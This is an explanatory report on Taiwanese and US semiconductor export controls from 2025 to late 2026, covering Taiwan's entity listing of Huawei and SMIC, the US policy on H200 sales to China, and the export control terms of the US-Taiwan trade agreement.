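Under the 2025 rule, Sophgo's description of its chip would no longer matter, because TSMC can determine the process, die area and package contents itself. The customer's identity is harder to verify. A front company that registers in an allied country, hides its Chinese owners and employs real engineers might qualify as an authorised designer, at least for a time. BIS tries to catch such companies with a questionnaire that the foundry must complete, including questions on whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anybody seems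 to be paying too much. A well-prepared front company can avoid both warning signs. According to The Straits Times, TSMC's own guidance from November 2026 goes further and requires checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Taiwan, the United States, Europe or Japan.

Checks of this kind still rely on documents that the customer supplies. A private research firm outside the control system exposed Sophgo through physical evidence when it opened a processor that Huawei had already built. By then Huawei had at least two million dies, which neither the halt to shipments nor a fine could recover. Taiwan, whose largest company had made the dies, did not restrict exports to Huawei under its own entity list until 2025.

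## 2025: Taiwan starts to use its own export controls

Taiwan designed its export control law mainly to keep goods away from nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US rules, and Taiwanese law would generally have let it continue. In June 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs put Huawei and SMIC on its own entity list. In September it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa over a diplomatic dispute, then reversed course within two days.

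### How Taiwanese law controls an export

Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), companies may export freely unless a restriction applies. The restriction most relevant to chips and servers is Article 13, which covers "strategic high-tech commodities". Anyone exporting them needs a permit, must truthfully declare the end user and the intended use, and may not change either without approval. The Act leaves the ministry to specify the commodities and the restricted destinations. The ministry can change both by publishing a notice, so Taiwan can widen its controls on AI chips without a new law. A separate rule limits the manufacturing technology that TSMC may use in its plants abroad.

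The ministry's notice on controlled goods and destinations, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), gives two main ways an export can come under control. The item may be on the controlled goods list, which combines separate lists of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) and military goods with extra lists for North Korea, Iran and Russia. An unlisted item can also be controlled if the buyer or the circumstances suggest a link to weapons.

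The second way is broad. The notice lists eight circumstances that count as a possible link to weapons, and any one of them is enough. One is that the buyer is on Taiwan's entity list, or that the ministry has warned the exporter about that buyer. Others include a buyer who will not say what the product is for, a price out of line with normal trade, and a freight forwarder as the final recipient for no good reason. An ordinary product can therefore become a strategic high-tech commodity because of who is buying it or how. *安永稅務焦點* (2026), the accounting firm EY's tax newsletter, gives the example of a small bakery that orders a sophisticated computer.

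Taiwan's list of controlled goods follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a few dozen governments coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Taiwan is not a member, but the ministry revises its lists every year to match, according to the Taipei Times. The US set its thresholds for AI chips outside these agreements, which helps to explain why Taiwan's list did not include such chips. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, did not confirm a plan to add them and AI servers until October 2026, according to the newspaper report *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (自由時報, 2026).

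The rules also depend on the destination. The notice names six restricted areas: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China. But China is restricted only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, etchers and ion implanters. Other strategic commodities going to China follow the rules for unrestricted destinations. EY's overview shows this was still the case in January 2026.

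This partial treatment appears to date from 2011. In August of that year Taiwan relaxed its restrictions on exports of integrated circuits, photomasks (the stencils used to print circuits) and other high-tech goods, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan relaxes restrictions on high-tech product export* (2011). The ministry pointed out that the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea did not have China on their ban lists, Seatrade Maritime News reported. Officials stressed that penalties for the 12 kinds of equipment would stay.

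Taiwan has been much stricter with Russia and Belarus. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Strategic High-tech Commodities*, lists semiconductors, circuits and even resistors among the goods Taiwanese companies may not export there. The ministry could have used the same law to restrict exports of ordinary chips to China, but China is a far more important customer.

### Permits and penalties

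The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require an exporter seeking a permit to submit the transaction documents and a statement of end use from the foreign buyer or its government. The permit is normally valid for six months and can cover several shipments. A company with an approved internal compliance programme can get a three-year permit covering several countries and buyers.

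An ordinary permit application takes three working days, according to the official flowchart, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024). If the buyer is on the entity list, other agencies check whether the product suits the stated use and whether the buyer may be involved in weapons proliferation. These checks have time limits of 10 and 15 working days, and an inter-agency meeting follows. The ministry's trade administration, which issues the permits, also collects the opinion of a US partner body. American officials could therefore comment on Taiwanese permit decisions well before the 2026 trade agreement.

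Whether an unauthorised export is a crime depends on the destination. Under Article 27, sending strategic commodities to a restricted area without permission is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million, about US$100,000. The court can fine the employer as well as the employee responsible, and the trade administration must suspend the exporter's right to trade or cancel its registration.

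For any other destination, Article 27-2 provides only administrative penalties. The trade administration may fine the company NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspend it from trading for one month to one year, or cancel its registration. The fine would mean little to a large server maker, but a suspension could do serious damage. Article 31 limits that damage by letting the company complete deals it made before the suspension, once the trade administration has verified them.

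### The same server for two Chinese buyers

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips to an AI company in Shanghai that is not on any list. US rules require a licence for the sale. Before any new controls, Taiwanese law required no permit if the sale looked normal, because neither the server nor the buyer was listed. The manufacturer also did not have to declare an end user under Article 13, because the server was not a strategic high-tech commodity.

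Taiwanese officials could warn the manufacturer that it might be breaking US rules, but they could not prosecute it for lacking a US licence. The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to find a violation of some other Taiwanese law, which could be harder to prove. Prosecutors detained suspected chip smugglers for the first time in May 2026, on a charge of falsifying documents.

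If the Shanghai company wanted delivery to a freight forwarder and could not explain why, the sale would need a permit. But the manufacturer would have to notice the problem itself, and ignoring it would bring only an administrative penalty because China is not a restricted area for servers. The same would be true if an existing entry on the dual-use list covered that model.

Now suppose the manufacturer sells the server to Huawei. Until June 2025, Taiwanese law treated Huawei like the Shanghai company, unless the ministry had individually warned the exporter about Huawei. Since then, the manufacturer has needed a permit, and customs officers should stop a shipment without one. But if the server still left Taiwan without a permit, nobody would go to prison under the Foreign Trade Act.

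| Sale | Taiwanese permit | Penalty for shipping without a required permit |
|---|---|---|
| AI server to an unlisted company in Shanghai | Needed only if a warning sign applies | Administrative |
| AI server to Huawei, before June 2025 | Needed only if a warning sign applies | Administrative |
| AI server to Huawei, since June 2025 | Needed | Administrative |
| Etching machine to any buyer in China | Needed | Criminal, up to five years in prison |

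The Shanghai company might also resell the server to Huawei. Taiwan could do little about this under its own law, because the manufacturer never had to declare an end user and the resale would take place inside China. The law also appears to require no permit for a server that passes through a Taiwanese port on its way to Huawei, since the transit rules apply only to goods bound for restricted areas.

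Taiwan's controls also don't apply to a server that a Taiwanese company builds in Mexico and ships directly from there. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule can cover such a server wherever it was built, and the ministry plans to align Taiwan's rules with the US rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026).

### Huawei and SMIC join the entity list

Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, including Huawei's units in Japan, Russia and Germany, appeared in an updated entity list on the website of Taiwan's trade administration on 14 June 2025. The ministry did not announce the change until the next day, Taipei Times reported. The two companies were among 601 additions from China, Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar, which brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).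 Before the update, the list included the Taliban, al-Qaeda and some Chinese companies, but none of China's leading technology companies or chipmakers.

The listing made little difference to the supply of finished chips. TSMC had stopped selling to Huawei directly long before, and the American listing had not stopped Sophgo's orders, nor would a Taiwanese one have done so.

The listing probably mattered more for chip factories. Huawei now needed SMIC and other Chinese plants to make its AI processors, and Taiwanese companies could help build and supply those plants. According to Taipei Times, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several of them were helping Huawei with infrastructure for a little-known network of chip plants across southern China. Taipei Times expected the listing to cut off at least some of Huawei's and SMIC's access to Taiwanese construction technology, materials and equipment.

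US rules did not fully cover this trade. Even Huawei's footnote 1 listing depends on the use of US technology, and a Taiwanese supplier of pipes or chemicals may use none. Taiwan's listing applies to any goods exported from Taiwan to Huawei, whatever technology went into them. It also gives Taiwanese customs officers their own legal grounds to stop a shipment. Taiwan already required permits to export the 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment to any customer in China, so the listing mainly extended controls to the other things a factory needs.

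Under the new requirement, Taiwanese suppliers may still sell to Huawei or SMIC if they get a permit, as AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) explained. An affiliate that the ministry has not named may be able to order as an unlisted buyer, which is a particular concern with a network of plants that kept its links to Huawei quiet. The Act controls trade in goods and the intellectual property attached to them, so it is less clear whether it would stop a Taiwanese contractor from sending engineers to work on a site in China.

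The Straits Times reported that, in response, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" and said this would only harm Taiwan. Huawei and SMIC did not comment at first.

Taipei presented the listing as a routine step to protect national security and prevent weapons proliferation. The trade administration said it mainly followed the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. The United States had listed Huawei in 2019, so relations with Washington and Beijing probably explain the timing better than any new evidence about the company. Earlier in 2025 President Lai Ching-te had called China a "foreign hostile force" for the first time, and that year he also promised to address US concerns about export controls.

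### Whether to copy the US list

The trade administration still updates the list every few months. In September 2025 it added 279 entities and removed seven, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* (2025). On 9 June 2026 it added 265, from countries including Iran, Russia, China, Mexico, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and removed 13. This left more than 11,480 entities on the list, according to the administration's press release, 中央社訊息平台's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*.

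The list therefore grew by about 6% in the year after Huawei joined it. That figure is a poor measure of how much AI hardware the list affects, because most entries have nothing to do with AI and a single entry such as Huawei can matter more than thousands of others.

Taiwan still does not list every organisation that the United States lists. In August 2026, a Taiwan-based researcher proposed that the government review the organisations Washington listed before 2022 and close the gaps in its own controls, without automatically adopting every US decision, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Some of those US listings directly affected Taiwan's chip industry, including the listing of Phytium, Alchip's former customer.

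Copying US listings automatically would be faster and would give a Chinese company less time to stock up in Taiwan after a US listing. But it would let Washington decide which customers Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply, even when Taiwan did not share its reasons for listing them. It could also make Taiwan's restrictions broader than the American ones, because an ordinary US entry applies only to items that US regulations cover, while a Taiwanese entry applies to all goods. A company that needs a US licence for a few American components would then need Taiwanese permits for everything it buys from Taiwan. Reviewing the entries one by one is slower but avoids this.

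### Chip restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan's other use of export controls in 2025 arose from a diplomatic dispute with South Africa, not from US rules or Chinese buyers. South Africa has diplomatic relations with Beijing, so Taiwan has two representative offices there instead of an embassy. On 21 July 2025 South Africa's foreign ministry announced that it was downgrading the offices and renaming them the Taipei Commercial Office in Johannesburg and in Cape Town. It also began to describe them as "international organizations" rather than a foreign representation. The two governments were also arguing about where Taiwan's main office should be. Taipei believed that South Africa was acting under pressure from Beijing.

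On 23 September, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that companies would need its approval to ship 47 products to South Africa (Tseng and Thompson, 2025, *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute*). The products that Tseng and Thompson name are mostly ordinary components, including memory chips, diodes and transistors, which go into cars, phones and household appliances. The Straits Times, however, later described the measure as a restriction on AI chips.

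The ministry argued that South Africa's actions endangered national security and public safety and could harm Taiwan's trade. It did not claim that South Africa might use these parts in weapons. Its argument closely matches Article 6 of the Foreign Trade Act, which lets the ministry suspend exports to a particular country on those grounds, so the ministry probably relied on that article instead of Article 13. Article 6 gives the ministry wide discretion over the goods, but the government must submit the measure to the legislature for ratification within a month and lift it when the cause ends.

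The measure did not last long enough for that, because Taiwan reversed course two days after announcing it. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said shortly afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon, but would have to respond if others harmed its interests. Beijing criticised Taiwan's actions.

The episode showed that Taiwan's government could restrict chip exports at short notice for its own diplomatic reasons, without waiting for Washington. It was too brief to show whether such pressure works. The quick reversal suggests the government saw a risk to Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier, which its chipmakers need in every market. Taiwan's leverage over South Africa was limited because buyers there could have found many of these components elsewhere, including memory from Korea. Taiwan has far more power over buyers of the most advanced chips, but the largest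 of them are American companies, and Taiwan could hardly threaten them while it depends on the United States for its security.

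## December 2025 to late 2026: the United States permits some chip sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Nvidia had not been allowed to sell such a powerful chip there since October 2023, when US rules stopped sales of the H800. The decision followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). According to a legal summary on JD Supra, Trump's offer also covered the MI325X, a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, and the US government would take a 25% fee.

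### The conditions for a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse any application to send such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which should stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20.

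To protect American buyers, the exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, and that foundries will not divert capacity from chips meant for US users.

Sales of a model to China are also capped at 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States between the model's launch and the date of the application. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of shipments, while the regulation adds up TPP. For a single model the result is the same, because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips.

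Other conditions concern the buyer. No military or weapons user may receive the chips or rent time on them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not pass on a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. BIS would struggle to enforce this because a company can copy a trained model like any other file.

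Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It checks the chip's TPP, memory and connection speed, and may test a sample instead of every chip. The test can catch an exporter who ships a stronger chip than the licence allows, but it can't show who will use the chip in China.

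### How the H200 compares with other Nvidia chips

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, up from 80, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's figures for the MI325X give a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS apparently set its ceiling just high enough to include that chip.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20's TPP | High-bandwidth memory, gigabytes |
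|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 6.7 | 141 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 59 | 288 |

The H20 has less than 2% of the TPP of a Rubin processor, Nvidia's current best, and the H200 has 11%. A Chinese company would need about nine H200s to match the TPP of one Rubin processor, and they would need more electricity and more wiring between chips.

### From Taiwan to China through the United States

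BIS reviews licences for the H200 case by case only when the chip is exported from the United States. It still presumes that it will refuse a licence if the same chip is exported from another country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, roughly 700 kilometres from Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, but a legal shipment to Tencent has to go through the United States, crossing the Pacific twice. Nvidia cannot avoid the licence requirement by shipping directly from Taiwan, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule brings chips made there under US law.

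The route therefore has four stages:

1. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan and packages it with memory.
2. The chip enters the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff.
3. A US laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. The exporter sends the chip to China under a BIS licence, and the Chinese government decides whether to let it in.

Trump imposed the 25% tariff on 14 January in Proclamation 11002, separately from BIS's rule, which does not mention it. He used a law that lets the president adjust import duties, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces New 25% Section 232 Tariff*. The tariff applies to certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Its performance thresholds match those in the licence rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises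 Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects this duty when the chips arrive. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) confirms that they cannot do so for these chips.

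Trump's announcement and the proclamation differ slightly on what the government receives. By law, the payment is a percentage of the chip's value at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. News reports often describe the payment as a 25% cut of each sale.

### What reached China

Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Financial Times put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, so the licences could have covered up to a million. In mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped so far, and Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible.

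The main obstacle was Beijing, because China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. By August it had let ByteDance and Tencent bring in about 10,000 chips each, but regulators wanted most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware adds that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips.

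In late August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). It then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter.

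The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips reported to be waiting to enter China. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost only $4,000, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia had therefore probably not counted most of the stockpile as sold. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits much better with Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

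In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, made largely for Chinese customers. Most of these may be the same chips as those in Hong Kong. Both numbers come from press reports rather than company accounts. Customs statistics would not help much, because Taiwan would record a chip on this route as an export to the United States, and the United States would record it as an export to Hong Kong, whether or not it ever reached the mainland.

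On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the company's chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

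Politics may have contributed to the halt. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Huang had resigned the week before over allegations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and that Nvidia's sales to China were under heightened scrutiny as a result. But the stockpile alone could explain the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while China was refusing to admit those already in Hong Kong.

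The halt was Nvidia's decision and did not change the January rule. BIS can still grant licences for the H200, but in late November Nvidia had no plans to ship any more under them.

### Whether to sell or withhold the chips

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and software tuned for one company's chips is slow and expensive to move to another's. Huawei would then have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips, and Washington could still cut off China's supply of Nvidia chips later.

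This only works if China buys the chips and comes to rely on them, and Beijing has tried to prevent both. Even before the rule took effect, Trump's adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August, Chinese-made chips were taking over that market. A company that buys 10,000 H200s to cover a shortage while moving its software to Huawei chips gains computing power without depending on Nvidia for long.

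Supporters of sales can reply that Chinese technology companies still want Nvidia's chips and that their government is holding them back. If Beijing allowed it, the companies might well buy in bulk. But they would remember the US restrictions on the H800 and H20. The United States gains leverage from a supply it can cut off, but a careful buyer will look for an alternative because of that risk.

The main argument for withholding the chips is that they add to China's computing power, regardless of how they affect its dependence. John Moolenaar's House committee had already objected to H20 sales in July 2025, and the H200 is much more powerful. Measured by TPP alone, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal about four million H20s or 68,000 Rubin processors. By Nvidia's estimate, that many Rubin processors would need about 170 megawatts of data-centre power, and the H200s would need considerably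 more. The 10,000 chips that one Chinese company received equal only about 1,100 Rubin processors, or 16 racks.

Supporters answer that the conditions limit the risk. China can receive at most half as many H200s as American customers have, and Americans can also buy Rubin chips. The rule excludes military users and puts American orders first.

These safeguards have gaps, however. The cap compares sales of one model and does not limit China's total computing power. The condition on delays protects only the exporter's US customers, and the condition on capacity mentions foundries but not memory makers. An H200 made for China could therefore use scarce memory that another designer, or a customer in Europe or Japan, needed for a newer chip.

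Supporters and opponents also make opposite assumptions about how many chips will be sold. Sales large enough to make China dependent on American chips would add a great deal to its computing power. A cap low enough to prevent that would leave most Chinese developers using other chips. Sales up to November were too small to test either argument properly. China's gain from each imported chip also depends on how many comparable chips its own factories can make.

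Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million if their import value equalled the sale price, which is a small sum for the US government. Nvidia more than doubled its data-centre revenue over the year with almost no revenue from China.

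### Taiwan's part in the decision

Taiwan had no formal part in the US decision, although the chips are made in its factories. US officials negotiated with China, and Nvidia lobbied them. BIS issued the rule without advance notice or a public comment period, so neither Taiwan's government nor TSMC had an official opportunity to object, though they may have shared their views privately.

The rule nevertheless affects how TSMC uses its factories, because an exporter can get a licence only if chips for American users come first. The US Treasury, not Taiwan, collects the tariff, which Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some advanced computing chips* (2026) describes as part of a wider effort to reduce reliance on chipmakers "in places like Taiwan". Taipei was negotiating its own tariff terms with Washington at the time, which gave it another reason to avoid a dispute over the H200.

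Taiwanese law gave the government little opportunity to intervene. An H200 bound for China leaves Taiwan as an ordinary shipment to the United States, and AI chips were not on the controlled goods list. TSMC could in theory have refused to make the chip, but that would have risked its relationship with one of its largest customers. If Taiwan adds AI chips to the list, exporters will have to declare the end user even when the first stop is the United States.

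## Early 2026: the trade agreement links Taiwan to US controls and moves production to the United States

On 15 January 2026, a day after President Trump put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on investment. On 12 February they signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART). The memorandum covers Taiwanese investment in the United States and how the United States will treat Taiwanese chips in return. The ART covers general tariffs and market access, and contains detailed Taiwanese commitments on export controls. The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so their unofficial missions, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), signed for them.

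### Tariffs and investment

Taiwan was negotiating over two US tariffs. One was the "reciprocal" tariff that Trump introduced in 2025 for most of the world. Taiwan's rate began at 32% and later fell to 20% on top of ordinary import duties, according to 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！* (2026). The new deal set it at 15% with the ordinary duty included. Under the formula in AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, importers would pay an 11% reciprocal tariff on a product with a 4% ordinary duty, so the total would fall from 24% to 15%. They would pay no reciprocal tariff on a product with an ordinary duty of 15% or more.

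The other tariff, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, matters more for chips. Trump used this national security law to impose January's 25% chip tariff, as well as tariffs on steel and cars. Semiconductors and information technology products make up over 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* (郭, 2026). Taiwan obtained a promise of the most favourable treatment for these goods under any future Section 232 tariff.

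The amount a company can import free of Section 232 tariffs depends on how much it builds in the United States. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a company building a US chip plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity tariff-free during construction. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the company's US output. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could bring in 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 once the plant runs at full capacity. During construction, the company pays a reduced rate on imports above the quota. Because the allowance shrinks when a plant opens, a company with large imports has a reason to start building another.

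Taiwan has secured these terms for a tariff that Washington has mostly not yet imposed. Focus Taiwan reported that the two sides had not settled the final rates and quotas when they signed the memorandum. In June Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, wanted the quotas and exemptions agreed before Washington introduced a broad chip tariff, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Until they were agreed, her view on the tariff's timing was "the later the better". Washington had still not issued the broad tariff in late November.

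In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to provide $250 billion in credit guarantees. Many headlines reported the sum, $500 billion. The two governments describe the guarantees differently. In the US version, which Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade, Investment* (2026) reproduces, Taiwan guarantees "at least" $250 billion to support additional investment. In Cheng's version, reported by Focus Taiwan, it guarantees "up to" that amount to support the investments already promised. If Cheng is right, the $500 billion total counts some of the money twice.

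The guarantees would cost Taiwan's government far less than $250 billion unless many borrowers defaulted. Cheng said it would cover 50–60% of each loan and set aside one dollar for every 15 to 20 it guaranteed, according to the government news site Taiwan Today. On $250 billion of loans, that gives

lowest reserve = 250 × 50% ÷ 20 = $6.25 billion,

highest reserve = 250 × 60% ÷ 15 = $10 billion.

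These match the government's own estimate of the funding needed. The guarantees themselves would total $125–150 billion, the most Taiwan could lose. TSMC can borrow cheaply without them. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, expected them to benefit mainly smaller Taiwanese suppliers, according to Transport Topics' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*.

### The export control commitments

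Article 5.2 of the ART would require Taiwan to change its export control law in several ways.

| Taiwan's commitment in the ART | Taiwanese law when it signed |
|---|---|
| Align export rules with US rules, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) on semiconductors | Controls applied to goods leaving Taiwan, and the controlled goods list did not include AI chips as such |
| Issue new rules against diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | China was a restricted area for only 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
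| Enforce the rules on export control and smuggling through both administrative and criminal action | Unauthorised exports of strategic goods were a crime only if they went to a restricted area |
| Begin legal reforms so that it can control unlisted goods for national security reasons unrelated to weapons of mass destruction | Unlisted goods came under control through a possible link to weapons |
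| Begin legal reforms to control intangible technologies | The law covered goods and the intellectual property attached to them |

The FDPR commitment could change the most, because the US rule can cover servers that Taiwanese companies build abroad, for example in Mexico. The ART does not specify how Taiwan should copy a rule based on the presence of American technology. Taiwan could add AI chips and servers to its own export control list, but that would not cover a plant in Mexico. It could cover one by claiming authority over foreign factories that use Taiwanese technology, or by requiring its companies to obey the American rule wherever they operate.

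Taiwan also promises to ensure that US controls are not "backfilled or undermined". Backfilling means selling restricted customers goods that US companies may no longer sell them. The clause is aimed at cases such as the Taiwanese suppliers that reportedly helped Huawei's network of chip plants after US companies had to withdraw.

The wording on the US Entity List is weaker. Taiwan is to cooperate and consult regularly "with a view to restricting" its people's dealings with organisations on that list and on two US Treasury sanctions lists. This does not oblige Taiwan to copy every entry, so it can continue to review listings one by one.

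All of these export control commitments except the one on the Entity List use firm language ("shall align", "shall establish"), but none has a deadline. By contrast, the ART gives Taiwan six months to accept cars built to American safety standards and five years to change its laws on trade unions. The agreement also contains no performance threshold for chips. Taiwan would have to follow US controls "in force", which Washington can change without asking Taipei, as it did for the H200 in January.

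The United States promises little in exchange for this part of the agreement. It will "take into account" Taiwan's security measures when it considers tariff exceptions, and it "may" do so when it applies its own export controls. Another clause leaves it free to impose further tariffs for economic or national security reasons. The agreement provides no court or arbitration panel to settle disputes. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement can consult the other government, where practicable, and then act under its own law. Either can withdraw with six months' notice. Taiwan would comply largely because it fears American tariffs, and it would have no comparable way to press the United States.

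The investment promises are even less binding. The ART's investment article commits Taiwan to work with the US authorities to "facilitate" new plants, but it contains no sums. The $250 billion figures come from the memorandum, and the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* uses the word "contemplates" to describe the memorandum's investment provisions. Taiwan's government can provide loans, guarantees and approvals, but TSMC's board decides whether TSMC builds another factory. The ART does give figures for purchases of American gas, oil, power equipment and aircraft, totaling $84.8 billion from 2025 to 2029, but Taiwan promises only to facilitate purchases by "certain enterprises".

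### A court ruling and a delayed vote

The US Supreme Court ruled in the same month as the signing that Trump's reciprocal tariffs had no valid legal basis. The ART's main concession to Taiwan's traditional industries was a 15% limit on those tariffs, so the ruling left it with nothing to limit. The ruling did not affect Section 232 or the memorandum, according to a government statement in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). In May, Washington formally put some of the memorandum's other Section 232 concessions into effect, including tariff limits for car parts and timber.

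The US government began rebuilding the general tariffs under other laws. It first imposed a temporary worldwide tariff of 10%. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reported that a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese goods replaced it on 24 July. The government imposed this tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which covers unfair trade practices, after an investigation into forced labour. On 25 November, after a second investigation, into excess manufacturing capacity, the US Trade Representative proposed a total rate of 15% for Taiwan, including ordinary duties and the July tariff. Japan, South Korea and the European Union would get the same rate.

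For now, Taiwanese machine tools and plastics face a lower rate (10%) than the one Taiwan negotiated (15%). The ART would give Taiwan some protection against a worse outcome. In the November proposal, the Trade Representative named 25% as an alternative rate for Taiwan if its consultations and commitments prove unsatisfactory.

Taiwan's legislature has not voted on either document. Cheng said on 26 November that the government would submit the ART and the memorandum together once the United States had completed the second Section 301 process, Newtalk reported. American officials are taking comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin hearings on 25 January, so ratification is very unlikely to begin before the new year. The ART takes effect the day after both sides have confirmed that their internal procedures are finished.

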